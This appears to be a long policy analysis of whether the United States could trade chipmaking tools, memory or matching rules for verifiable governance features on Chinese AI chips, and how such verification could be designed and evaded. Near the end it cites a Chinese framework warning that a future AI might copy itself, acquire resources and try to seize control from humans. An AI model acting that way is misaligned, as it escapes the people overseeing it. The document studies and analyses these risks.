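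EUV machines would leave the seller with more control in one respect. They make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, which gradually dirties the mirrors, and they need even more specialised maintenance than DUV machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. But an EUV machine that foreigners could switch off would create the kind of dependence that Beijing most wants to avoid.

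Washington could also never take back what Chinese engineers learned from having a working machine. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a similar objection to selling China the best American chips, saying it would be "dumb" to sell them to a country that could copy them and leap ahead. The objection is stronger for EUV, because China is already trying to build its own machine. Location checks would be far too little in return, and Washington would be very unlikely to offer EUV for anything short of a broad agreement to limit AI development.

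### Would Beijing accept the dependence?

China is working hard to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the authorities had told chipmakers, under an unpublished rule, to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The same month it reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

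Beijing has also been cautious about buying American chips when Washington allows it. Researchers at Fudan University noted in May that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any. They thought China was unlikely to rely on supply chains it considers unstable for critical computing. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a similar principle, that China should not let its security depend on its main rival.

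Tools are a different case because China still buys the ones it cannot make. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, according to Faisal. Reuters reported that officials relaxed the domestic-equipment rule for advanced production lines where Chinese tools were not yet good enough. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but that Chinese lithography machines are not. Beijing would probably accept foreign lithography machines temporarily, as it would foreign memory, while it keeps funding its own.

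ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML has an interest in saying so, and China has been replacing foreign tools even while it could still buy many of them. An offer to service those tools might slow this effort slightly, but Beijing would be foolish to abandon it in return for permits that Washington could revoke.

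The two governments would also want different things from a deal. Beijing would prefer machines and large stocks of spare parts, which it could keep if relations broke down, while Washington would prefer to sell servicing by the month. A compromise might combine a few older DUV machines with long-term servicing, but each machine Washington added would make servicing a smaller part of the offer and so reduce Washington's leverage.

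### Why Washington needs The Hague and Tokyo

ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell its immersion machines to China, and Tokyo Electron and Nikon need Japanese licences for their advanced tools. Washington can block some of these sales by claiming jurisdiction over the American technology involved, but it cannot order either government to approve one. Any offer of these tools would therefore need at least one ally's consent.

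The Dutch would probably agree to servicing, since they already allow it and ASML profits from it. Getting them to stop if China broke its promises would be harder. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the proposed US law puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that if the act became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider European countermeasures. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) adds that the prime minister is seeking support from other European countries.

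Beijing would not believe a threat to withdraw service if it expected the Dutch to keep providing it. The three governments would have to agree in advance on which violations would end service, and perhaps compensate ASML and Tokyo Electron for lost sales. The Dutch might accept this arrangement more readily than the MATCH Act, because it would let ASML keep its Chinese business as long as China complied. Japan would have to make a similar promise, or Tokyo Electron could keep servicing the etching and deposition tools after ASML had left.

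Beijing can also approach the allies directly. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met Sjoerdsma in July and called for secure chip supply chains (Li 2026, *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission*). If China can keep Dutch servicing for its chipmaking tools through ordinary trade diplomacy, it has no reason to offer governance features in exchange.

### Building the capacity that the checks are meant to cover

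American officials have usually tried to keep tool controls out of trade negotiations. Rhodium Group calls these controls foundational because they aim to hold back China's own chip production, and distinguishes them from controls that Washington imposes to trade away. Selling China tools in return for checks on its chips would help it make many more chips, some of which might never enter the scheme.

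Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, includes scenarios for 2030 in which Washington strictly enforces its controls. In these scenarios, American computing power is 17 times what Chinese firms can use if China's chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows quickly. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms can use 3.4 times as much computing power in the fast case as in the slow one. Rhodium did not model a sale of chipmaking tools, but a large one could help move China from the slow case towards the fast one.

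A defender of the offer could reply that China may reach the fast path anyway, in which case checks on the chips would be better than none. That may be true, but Beijing will make concessions for tools only to the extent that they get it there sooner. The more confident Washington is that China will succeed alone, the less it can expect in return. Tools valuable enough to win real concessions would probably also speed China up.

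Servicing partly avoids this problem because it maintains existing capacity. It could also help inspectors. Lithography machines record how many wafers they expose, so engineers with access to those logs could estimate the most chips a factory could have made. If the logs showed 1 million exposures and each wafer needed at least 50, the factory could have produced at most 20,000 wafers. Inspectors could compare that limit with the number of chips Huawei declared, which would make a large undeclared batch harder to hide. Beijing would see this as a serious intrusion into SMIC's business. The engineers would also need protection from pressure to falsify the records, since most would be Chinese citizens.

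The most plausible bargain involving tools is therefore continued servicing in return for location checks on new Ascend chips. It would give China little that it does not already have, and Washington could end the servicing if the checks failed, provided that the Dutch and Japanese agreed. Beijing's acceptance would depend largely on whether it believed that the servicing would otherwise end, which the Dutch are currently trying to prevent.

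## Would China accept if American chips carried the same features?

Washington could offer to put its own chips under the same rules instead of shipping memory or tools to China. That would answer the obvious Chinese objection that the United States wants checks it would not accept itself. The offer's value depends on what the two countries would have in common.

### Same features, same inspections or same limits

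Reciprocity could mean that both countries' chips carry the same feature, so that an Nvidia chip in Virginia responds to location checks just as an Ascend chip in Inner Mongolia does. It could mean equal inspection rights, with Chinese inspectors visiting American data centres if American inspectors may visit Chinese ones. It could also mean equal limits on computing power, such as a cap on the number of chips each country uses or on the size of a training run.

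These affect the balance between the two countries very differently. Suppose the United States has 72 units of computing power and China has 10, close to Epoch AI's estimates of their percentages of the world total.

| Rule, identical for both | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on every chip | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Use at most 80 percent of current chips | 57.6 | 8 | 7.2 to 1 |
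| Use at most 20 units | 20 | 10, with room to reach 20 | 2 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 |
| Use at most 10 units | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

With location checks, China would report on every chip it has and still have about a seventh of America's computing power. If each country were capped at 20 units, the United States would lose 52 units, nearly three-quarters of its total, while China would lose nothing and could double what it has.

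Some rules fall between these extremes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing and limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent. If both countries applied the rule, American research computing would fall from 47.5 units to 14.4 and Chinese from 6.6 to 2. The absolute gap would shrink a lot, but the ratio would not change. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even when companies try to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the United States could hide 4.3 units, more than twice China's research allowance.

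Equal inspection rights can be just as lopsided. Suppose the United States has 100 large AI data centres, China has 20, and each side may visit ten a year. American inspectors would see half of China's sites, while Chinese inspectors would see a tenth of America's. If each side could instead visit a tenth of the other's sites, China would get ten visits and the United States two. Both rules are equal in some sense, so negotiators would argue over which to use.

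### What both countries would owe under the treaty proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most demanding of the proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while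 engineers developed tamper-resistant features that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.

An H100 working at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the banned level of training in about 12 days. Sixteen would take two years. America's millions of additional chips would therefore give it almost no advantage in training, although it could still run existing models for far more customers than China could. The ban would also limit both countries to less training than their companies have already done. By the draft's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount of computation, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times.

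Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, which they accept because they consider the alternative worse, and that the political will for it does not exist. Beijing would have more reason to want this agreement than any other form of reciprocity, since it would remove much of the disadvantage that Huawei cannot remove with its own chips for years.

Equal duties need not include a ceiling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes how states could check compliance with many different rules. One such rule would require developers to test, before releasing a new model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Each state would declare its large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips working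 for months, and the others would check the declarations and search for undeclared chips. This testing rule would hold the leader back much less than a ceiling, because companies that passed the tests could keep growing.

The title's "six layers of verification" are separate ways of checking:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
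- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think the three methods that rely on people could start soonest, while the technical ones need much more research before they could withstand a determined state. But the methods that rely on people would work less well in China, because an American engineer can report a violation to a journalist or a court at much less risk than a Chinese engineer can. If both countries had the same interview rights, Beijing would probably learn more about American laboratories than Washington would about Chinese ones.

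Aarne and Petrie's proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are tamper-resistant modules that can prove or enforce rules on a chip. An international body would keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres on all sides, and foreign representatives from every major bloc would be present in the factories. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, so if it also helped produce or fit the modules, equal treatment could put Chinese officials inside Taiwanese factories, which Taiwan's government would have good reason to refuse.

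Aarne and Petrie also want states to register chips that lack the module. This is important for an equal deal, because a rule that covered only new chips would let the five big American firms keep the 14 million H100-equivalents they held at the end of 2025 outside the scheme. That is about 15 times the computing power of all the AI chips that Chinese designers have ever supplied. Beijing would probably not consider the deal equal unless the United States at least declared its older chips.

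### Why the Chip Security Act is not an offer to China

Congress is already considering location checks for American chips. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require exporters to use some mechanism that shows whether advanced AI chips have reached smugglers. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the department a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the mechanism, which could be timed signals or just periodic audits (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill would also allow two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so those might not arrive until the end of 2030.

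The bill is not yet law. In mid-November, negotiators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the chip-tracking bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, American firms could hardly tell Beijing that their own chips cannot carry a feature that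 Washington wants on Huawei's.

The act would still not provide reciprocity, because it covers only chips that companies export or move around abroad. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas would need no mechanism. Reports of missing chips would go to the Commerce Department, which wants to know whether they have reached China or another forbidden destination.

If Beijing passed an identical law, Huawei would have to track the Ascend chips it sells to Malaysia, for instance, and report missing ones to a Chinese ministry. Washington would learn nothing about the Ascends in Inner Mongolia. Each government would know only about its own exports, and both countries' domestic chips would go unchecked.

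An offer to China would have to extend the checks to chips inside the United States and share the results with Chinese officials or an international body. The bill could make that easier because exporters would gain experience with the technology. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later.

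### Who in Washington would accept limits

Americans have become more willing to limit AI development this year. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An AP-NORC poll in early October found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, as the blogger josefely (2026) notes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*.

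Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has published the most detailed plan from an industry leader. The last step in his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and has suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

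Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will experiment with a 14-day wait.

These limits would bind American laboratories but give Beijing nothing to check. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for dealing with China: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip sales. A Chinese official would see a plan that slows American laboratories but also tightens restrictions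 on China.

At least one Chinese engineer already distrusts Anthropic, the company behind the plan. A researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek argued in a blog post, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, that everyone should have cheap access to the best AI, and objected especially to Anthropic controlling it. The post expresses the researcher's personal view rather than Beijing's.

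American limits would also give Washington less leverage if Congress passed them regardless of what China did, since China would get a slower competitor without agreeing to anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The essay *America First* questions whether China would catch up, on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and considers whether the United States could slow down alone. If it could, Washington would have less reason to make concessions in exchange for checks on Chinese chips. An American limit would work as an offer only if it lapsed when China did not match it.

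The Trump administration opposes even limits on AI that it would set itself. Bloomberg reported in November that Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected international bodies' efforts to control AI centrally. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture, in which big companies seek rules that protect them from competitors. Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

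The White House has been more open to cooperation that doesn't restrict American firms. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends evaluators inside AI companies, and that the administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither commits the United States to anything like equal limits on computing power, and this administration is very unlikely to offer such limits. A later administration might, particularly after a serious accident.

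### Would Washington open its data centres?

Location checks on commercial American chips would reveal little that is secret. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their capacity. The law would be a bigger obstacle. The US government would probably need new legislation to require a feature on chips that Nvidia sells in the United States, and the companies that buy those chips would lobby against it.

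Physical inspection would be much harder to accept. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data centre staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. American data centres hold model weights, and anyone who copied them would have the model. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its weights better, and it would not want to admit inspectors the Chinese government had chosen.

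Baker and colleagues suggest ways to check a computation without showing inspectors the model or data, including small computing clusters that both sides could guard. Until engineers have built and tested such systems, American companies have strong reasons to refuse any inspection beyond counting chips.

Washington and Beijing would almost certainly both keep their military data centres closed, much as the nuclear-weapon states open only chosen civilian sites to IAEA inspectors. But an exemption for military computing would raise the same problem as every other equal rule. If each country could exempt a tenth of its computing power, the United States would have 7.2 unchecked units and China 1, so the American exemption would equal 72 percent of China's total computing power. If each could exempt one unit, that would be 10 percent of China's computing power and 1.4 percent of America's, and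 the Pentagon would probably object. Each side would also need a way to tell whether the other was moving commercial work into its exempt sites.

### What Beijing would get from each version

Matching features would give Beijing very little useful information, since it can already estimate how much computing American companies have. Equal treatment might make the arrangement easier for China's leaders to defend at home than being singled out for inspection. But China would still give up the secrecy around its own chips, and secrecy benefits the weaker side more. Workload checks on American chips could also hurt Chinese firms, because they would cover the work those firms do on rented chips abroad.

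Beijing would value equal inspection rights more, because Chinese inspectors could learn how the leading laboratories work, and Washington would resist them for the same reason. Beijing would value equal ceilings most, but American negotiators could not easily justify them unless they believed AI was dangerous enough to make their lead a liability.

Matching features on commercial chips are therefore the most credible American offer, and the two countries could start small. For example, each might choose one commercial data centre, put location checks on its chips for six months and let an international body run the servers. If the trial worked, they could extend the checks in rounds, with each country registering a tenth of its commercial computing power at a time. In the 72-to-10 example, the United States would register 7.2 units in each round and China 1, so neither would reveal everything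 first.

Beijing would probably find a shared requirement easier to accept than one aimed at China alone. Even so, it would have little reason to extend the checks to every Ascend chip unless Washington also offered something China needed more, such as memory.

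## Can the features be designed so that Beijing need not fear spying or shutdown?

Beijing would weigh any offer from Washington against the risk that a governance feature would let foreigners spy on Chinese data centres or switch them off. China's internet regulator has already raised both fears about an American chip. Researchers have proposed designs that would ease these fears, but most of these designs would also give inspectors less information.

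### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to enter or control a device) in the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. According to a translation of the notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The notice gave no technical evidence of a back door.

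Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and followed with a longer public reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The reply compared built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined public confidence in it. Nvidia did not object to monitoring software that runs with the owner's knowledge and consent.

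After the denial, a commentator at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, as reported in Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. China Media Project later pointed out that the commentary ran on the paper's WeChat account, not in print, and so carried less official weight than foreign coverage suggested. By 12 August, the authorities had discouraged Chinese firms from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

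The regulator does not appear to have published any finding since. Beijing's most recent public complaint came in November 2026, when foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop inventing spy stories as an excuse for a technology blockade, according to 新京报's *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026). Mao was answering a question about alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, not about back doors.

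The accusation suited Beijing commercially. It came about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales, as CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* noted, and ten days after the Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. But it had some basis, since Congressman Bill Foster had told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act is milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and forbids features that could disable a chip without due process. That safeguard is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials, because it relies on American due process.

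Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that proves where each chip is. The tool's records feed Commerce Department audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool does not shut chips down, but a Chinese official could fairly point out that monitoring Nvidia once described as optional is now compulsory for some customers.

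### Four fears and the designs that answer them

Huawei would control the design of an Ascend chip, but Beijing would worry about any features that foreigners asked Huawei to add. That worry combines several fears, which need different remedies.

| Fear | Example | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | Inspectors copy a Chinese company's model or learn who its customers are | Answer one agreed question, and check samples of work inside a sealed facility |
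| Foreign shutdown | Washington stops Chinese data centres during a crisis over Taiwan | Build features that can report on a chip but cannot stop it |
| Hidden weaknesses | A security processor has a flaw that only its foreign designers know about | Publish the design for both sides to review, or use one processor from each side |
| Targeting data | A register of sites helps an enemy choose what to bomb or hack | Report approximate locations |

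### Reports without an off switch

Shutdown is the easiest fear to address. In a verification-only design, the security hardware measures something, signs the result and sends it out. The AI chip doesn't need a reply to keep running, so nobody can shut it down by withholding one, as they could with an offline licence.

Negotiators would still have to decide who controls the feature's software. A feature that can only report today could gain an off switch through an update, so Beijing would want a veto over updates. Washington would want one too, since a Chinese update could make the reports false. Requiring both governments to sign every update would protect each from the other, but it would slow fixes for security flaws.

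Tamper protection can also reintroduce the risk of shutdown. The devices that Aarne and Petrie describe would disable themselves if someone tried to open them, and a faulty sensor might trigger this. A gentler version would erase the device's signing key and leave the AI chip running. The chip could no longer produce valid reports, so an inspector would have to visit.

Washington would lose the ability to stop a violation as it happened. If China trained a forbidden model, the chips would keep working while the two governments disputed the violation. Washington would need another remedy, such as halting deliveries of memory. Baker and colleagues are cautious about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That safeguard would help Beijing only if Beijing were one of those parties, and then it could block action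 against itself.

### Location without a target list

A remote location check might reveal only a chip's general location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If the time a chip takes to reply shows that it is within 600 kilometres of a server, it could be anywhere in an area of 1.1 million square kilometres, more than a tenth of China. The report to inspectors could be even less detailed, giving only a code number that does not identify the site and a yes or no to whether the chip is inside the agreed circle.

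A circle this large would be little use to a missile planner, but it would also miss a move from a commercial data centre to a military one 100 kilometres away. A smaller circle would catch more such moves but reveal more about where the chips are. Foreigners already know about the largest commercial sites, so Beijing would have more to lose at smaller sites they have not found.

Designs that protect a company's models can make this exposure worse. Someone has to install and inspect any equipment attached to a cluster, and that person has to know exactly where the cluster is. Beijing may therefore have to choose between hiding its sites and hiding what runs on them.

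### One claim, from the chip to the inspector

Suppose a Chinese cloud company declares that a cluster of 1,024 Ascend 950DTs only runs existing models and does no training. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives this as an example of a claim worth checking. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wants the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims and withhold everything else, including model weights, training data and customers' data. An illustrative month of checking, which combines several research proposals, might go like this:

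1. Each chip attests to the software it loaded at startup. The company also registers its models by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a formula computes from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can work back from it to the contents.
2. Network taps copy the data entering and leaving the cluster. A tap can be a piece of glass that diverts a little of the light in a fibre-optic cable, so it cannot send commands back. A device beside it hashes each request and answer and gives inspectors only the hashes.
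3. At the end of the month, inspectors choose 300 answers at random.
4. The company takes the full records of those answers to a small computing cluster in a sealed facility that both sides guard. The machines there compare the records with the hashes, so the company cannot substitute others.
5. The machines run the registered models on the same requests and check whether the answers agree.
6. Inspectors receive a pass or a fail, and the machines erase their memory.

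If one answer in a hundred came from an unregistered model, 300 samples would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. If only one in a thousand did, the chance would fall to 26 percent. The comparison must also allow some tolerance, because two runs of the same model often differ slightly in their arithmetic, and a cheater could try to hide small changes within it.

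A clean sample shows that the declared answers were genuine, but the chips could also have done undeclared work. Inspectors would therefore also need compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the most the chips could have done. The cluster has about 737,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the re-run samples imply that the answers took 650,000 of them, 87,000 are unexplained. At half their top speed, the chips could do about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in those hours. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a training run of that size would be well below the banned level but 16 times the level that requires approval. The inspector could rule out a banned training run at this site in this month, but not a smaller one.

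Network traffic can also help show whether chips are training a model or only running one. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Sending text needs little capacity, since 100,000 word fragments a second at four bytes each is 0.4 megabytes a second. Groups that train a model together have to exchange far more. With 100 billion weights at two bytes each, every update would be 200 gigabytes. Over a link carrying 10 megabytes a second, one update would take more than five hours and 10,000 updates would take over six years.

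Engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this limit. If they compressed the updates a hundredfold, the same run would take 23 days. A single group of 128 Ascends could pass the banned level in about six months without sending anything out. A hard cap on the connection would also be an enforcement feature, so a verification-only deal would have to measure the traffic instead.

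At the end of the month, the inspector knows the size of the cluster, roughly how busy it was, how much data went in and out, and whether the sampled answers came from registered models. The inspector has not seen the models, the requests, the answers or the customers' names. Beijing might still object to sharing how busy the site was, because that would help a foreign analyst judge how well Ascend chips perform in practice.

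A cluster could also pass every check as a site that only runs models while doing much of the computation for a training run in another province. Companies use existing models to write practice material and attempt problems, then train new models on the results elsewhere. Inspectors could detect this work only by looking at the content of the requests, which the scheme is designed to hide.

### The sealed facility

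Keeping secrets inside the facility where the sample is re-run conflicts with convincing inspectors that nobody has rigged the machines. If the machines stay in China and no foreigner may examine them afterwards, the Chinese model is safe, but the inspector cannot be sure that a pass is genuine. Weapons inspectors have faced the same difficulty with information barriers, which measure a warhead and display only a pass or a fail.

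One partial solution is for China to supply ten identical machines and let inspectors choose nine to take apart before any machine handles secrets. If one machine is rigged, inspectors have a 90 percent chance of dismantling it, and if all ten are rigged, they have nine chances to notice.

Rounding differs between makes of chip, so a fair re-run of work from an Ascend cluster would probably need Ascend chips in the facility. Inspectors would then rely on Chinese hardware to check Chinese hardware. They could at least take the chips at random from working data centres, so that China could not prepare a special batch.

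### Hardware that both sides can trust

Aarne and Petrie note that people have suspected the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Beijing would assume that an American-designed security processor might contain a similar hidden weakness, and Washington would assume the same of a Chinese one.

Publishing the design would help. Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip, and seL4, a small operating-system core, as possible starting points. But a subtle flaw can survive public scrutiny, especially in the tamper-proof enclosure, because engineers cannot mathematically prove that a box is hard to open, as they can with some properties of software. This is the main reason to design the enclosure jointly.

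Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the finished chip follows it. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its design files still needs research. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that a government that had tampered with a batch could not direct it to a particular laboratory.

If the security processor were separate from the AI chip, Huawei would not have to show reviewers the Ascend itself. But reviewers then could not confirm that the Ascend sends the processor accurate information.

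If the two governments could not agree on one processor, each could make its own to the same specification. In this design, also from Aarne and Petrie, everything passes through both processors, and their outputs have to match. An American processor could not slip extra information into a report, and a Chinese one could not falsify a report, because the other processor's output would not match. Other countries could trust the pair as long as they believed the two makers were not colluding.

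In the example Aarne and Petrie give, a mismatch between the processors locks the device. That would bring back the fear of shutdown, because Washington could stop a Chinese chip by making the American processor give a wrong answer. A version fit for Ascend would discard the report, call an inspector and leave the chip running. Inspectors would know that the processors disagreed but not which one was at fault, and China could cause mismatches deliberately to avoid reporting.

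Using two processors also doesn't protect against false inputs. If the Ascend reports half the work it did, both will sign the wrong figure. A network tap helps because it reads traffic directly from the cable.

Both processors would sit in an enclosure, which each side also has to trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since an American manufacturer would have a strong incentive to make a box that Chinese engineers could not open. Beijing would then have to keep Americans away from the chips, in case the manufacturer had left itself a way in. Aarne and Petrie would not swap the processors this way, because a deliberate flaw in one could let one side restrict the other's chips.

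Duplicating the security hardware would add about $1,000 to the cost of an Ascend 950DT, according to one illustrative estimate. Getting Chinese and American engineers to agree on a specification would probably be harder than paying for the extra hardware.

### What engineers have tested

Amodo and Lucid Computing, a startup, are testing parts of these designs on Nvidia hardware. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of H200 servers, using network taps and DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers despite small differences between runs. It is also working on hashing network traffic, inferring a chip's activity from its power use, and wiping memory so that nothing can stay hidden there during a check.

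Lucid runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to break the verification methods. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. That independence matters a lot because these systems would face attacks from a determined state. Amodo's account of the two projects describes ongoing work and gives no results.

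Neither project mentions Ascend, and there appears to be no public test of these methods on any Chinese AI chip. Some of the work would carry over. A glass splitter works on any fibre-optic cable, and Baker and colleagues think taps could be fitted to existing chips, although the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip. If so, checks could begin before Huawei redesigned its Ascend chips. But Huawei connects its chips with its own technology instead of Nvidia's, so engineers would have to learn to interpret the traffic. They would also have to measure how much two honest runs differ on Ascend.

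The methods are immature even on Nvidia chips. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of them needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. That gives Beijing a reason to wait, because a deal signed soon would rely more on foreign inspectors and less on devices that protect its secrets.

A joint trial on a rack of Ascend chips with no commercially valuable models on it would carry very little risk for Beijing. The obstacles may be on the American side. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules, so an American laboratory might need the department's permission to take part. Chinese engineers should attack the system, since Beijing would trust their findings more than an assurance from Washington or Nvidia.

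## Does fear of an AI catastrophe give Beijing a reason of its own?

Washington would have to supply the memory and machinery and accept the matching rules, but fear of an AI catastrophe might give Beijing some reason to act without those concessions. If China's leaders believed that advanced AI could cause a disaster, they might want checks on everyone's chips, including their own. They have publicly acknowledged the danger, and the two governments have discussed AI risk several times since 2024. But no public account of those meetings mentions governance features on chips, or any other way to verify a promise.

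### The dangers both governments name

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, the Chinese government called for AI to stay under human control and asked states to work together to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing it. It also urged major powers to be careful with military AI.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee went into more detail in its AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first version, from September 2024, it warned that a future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, grades risks by severity and covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the closest thing China has to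 an official classification of the risks from the most advanced models. The framework is guidance, though, so companies can ignore it without breaking a law.

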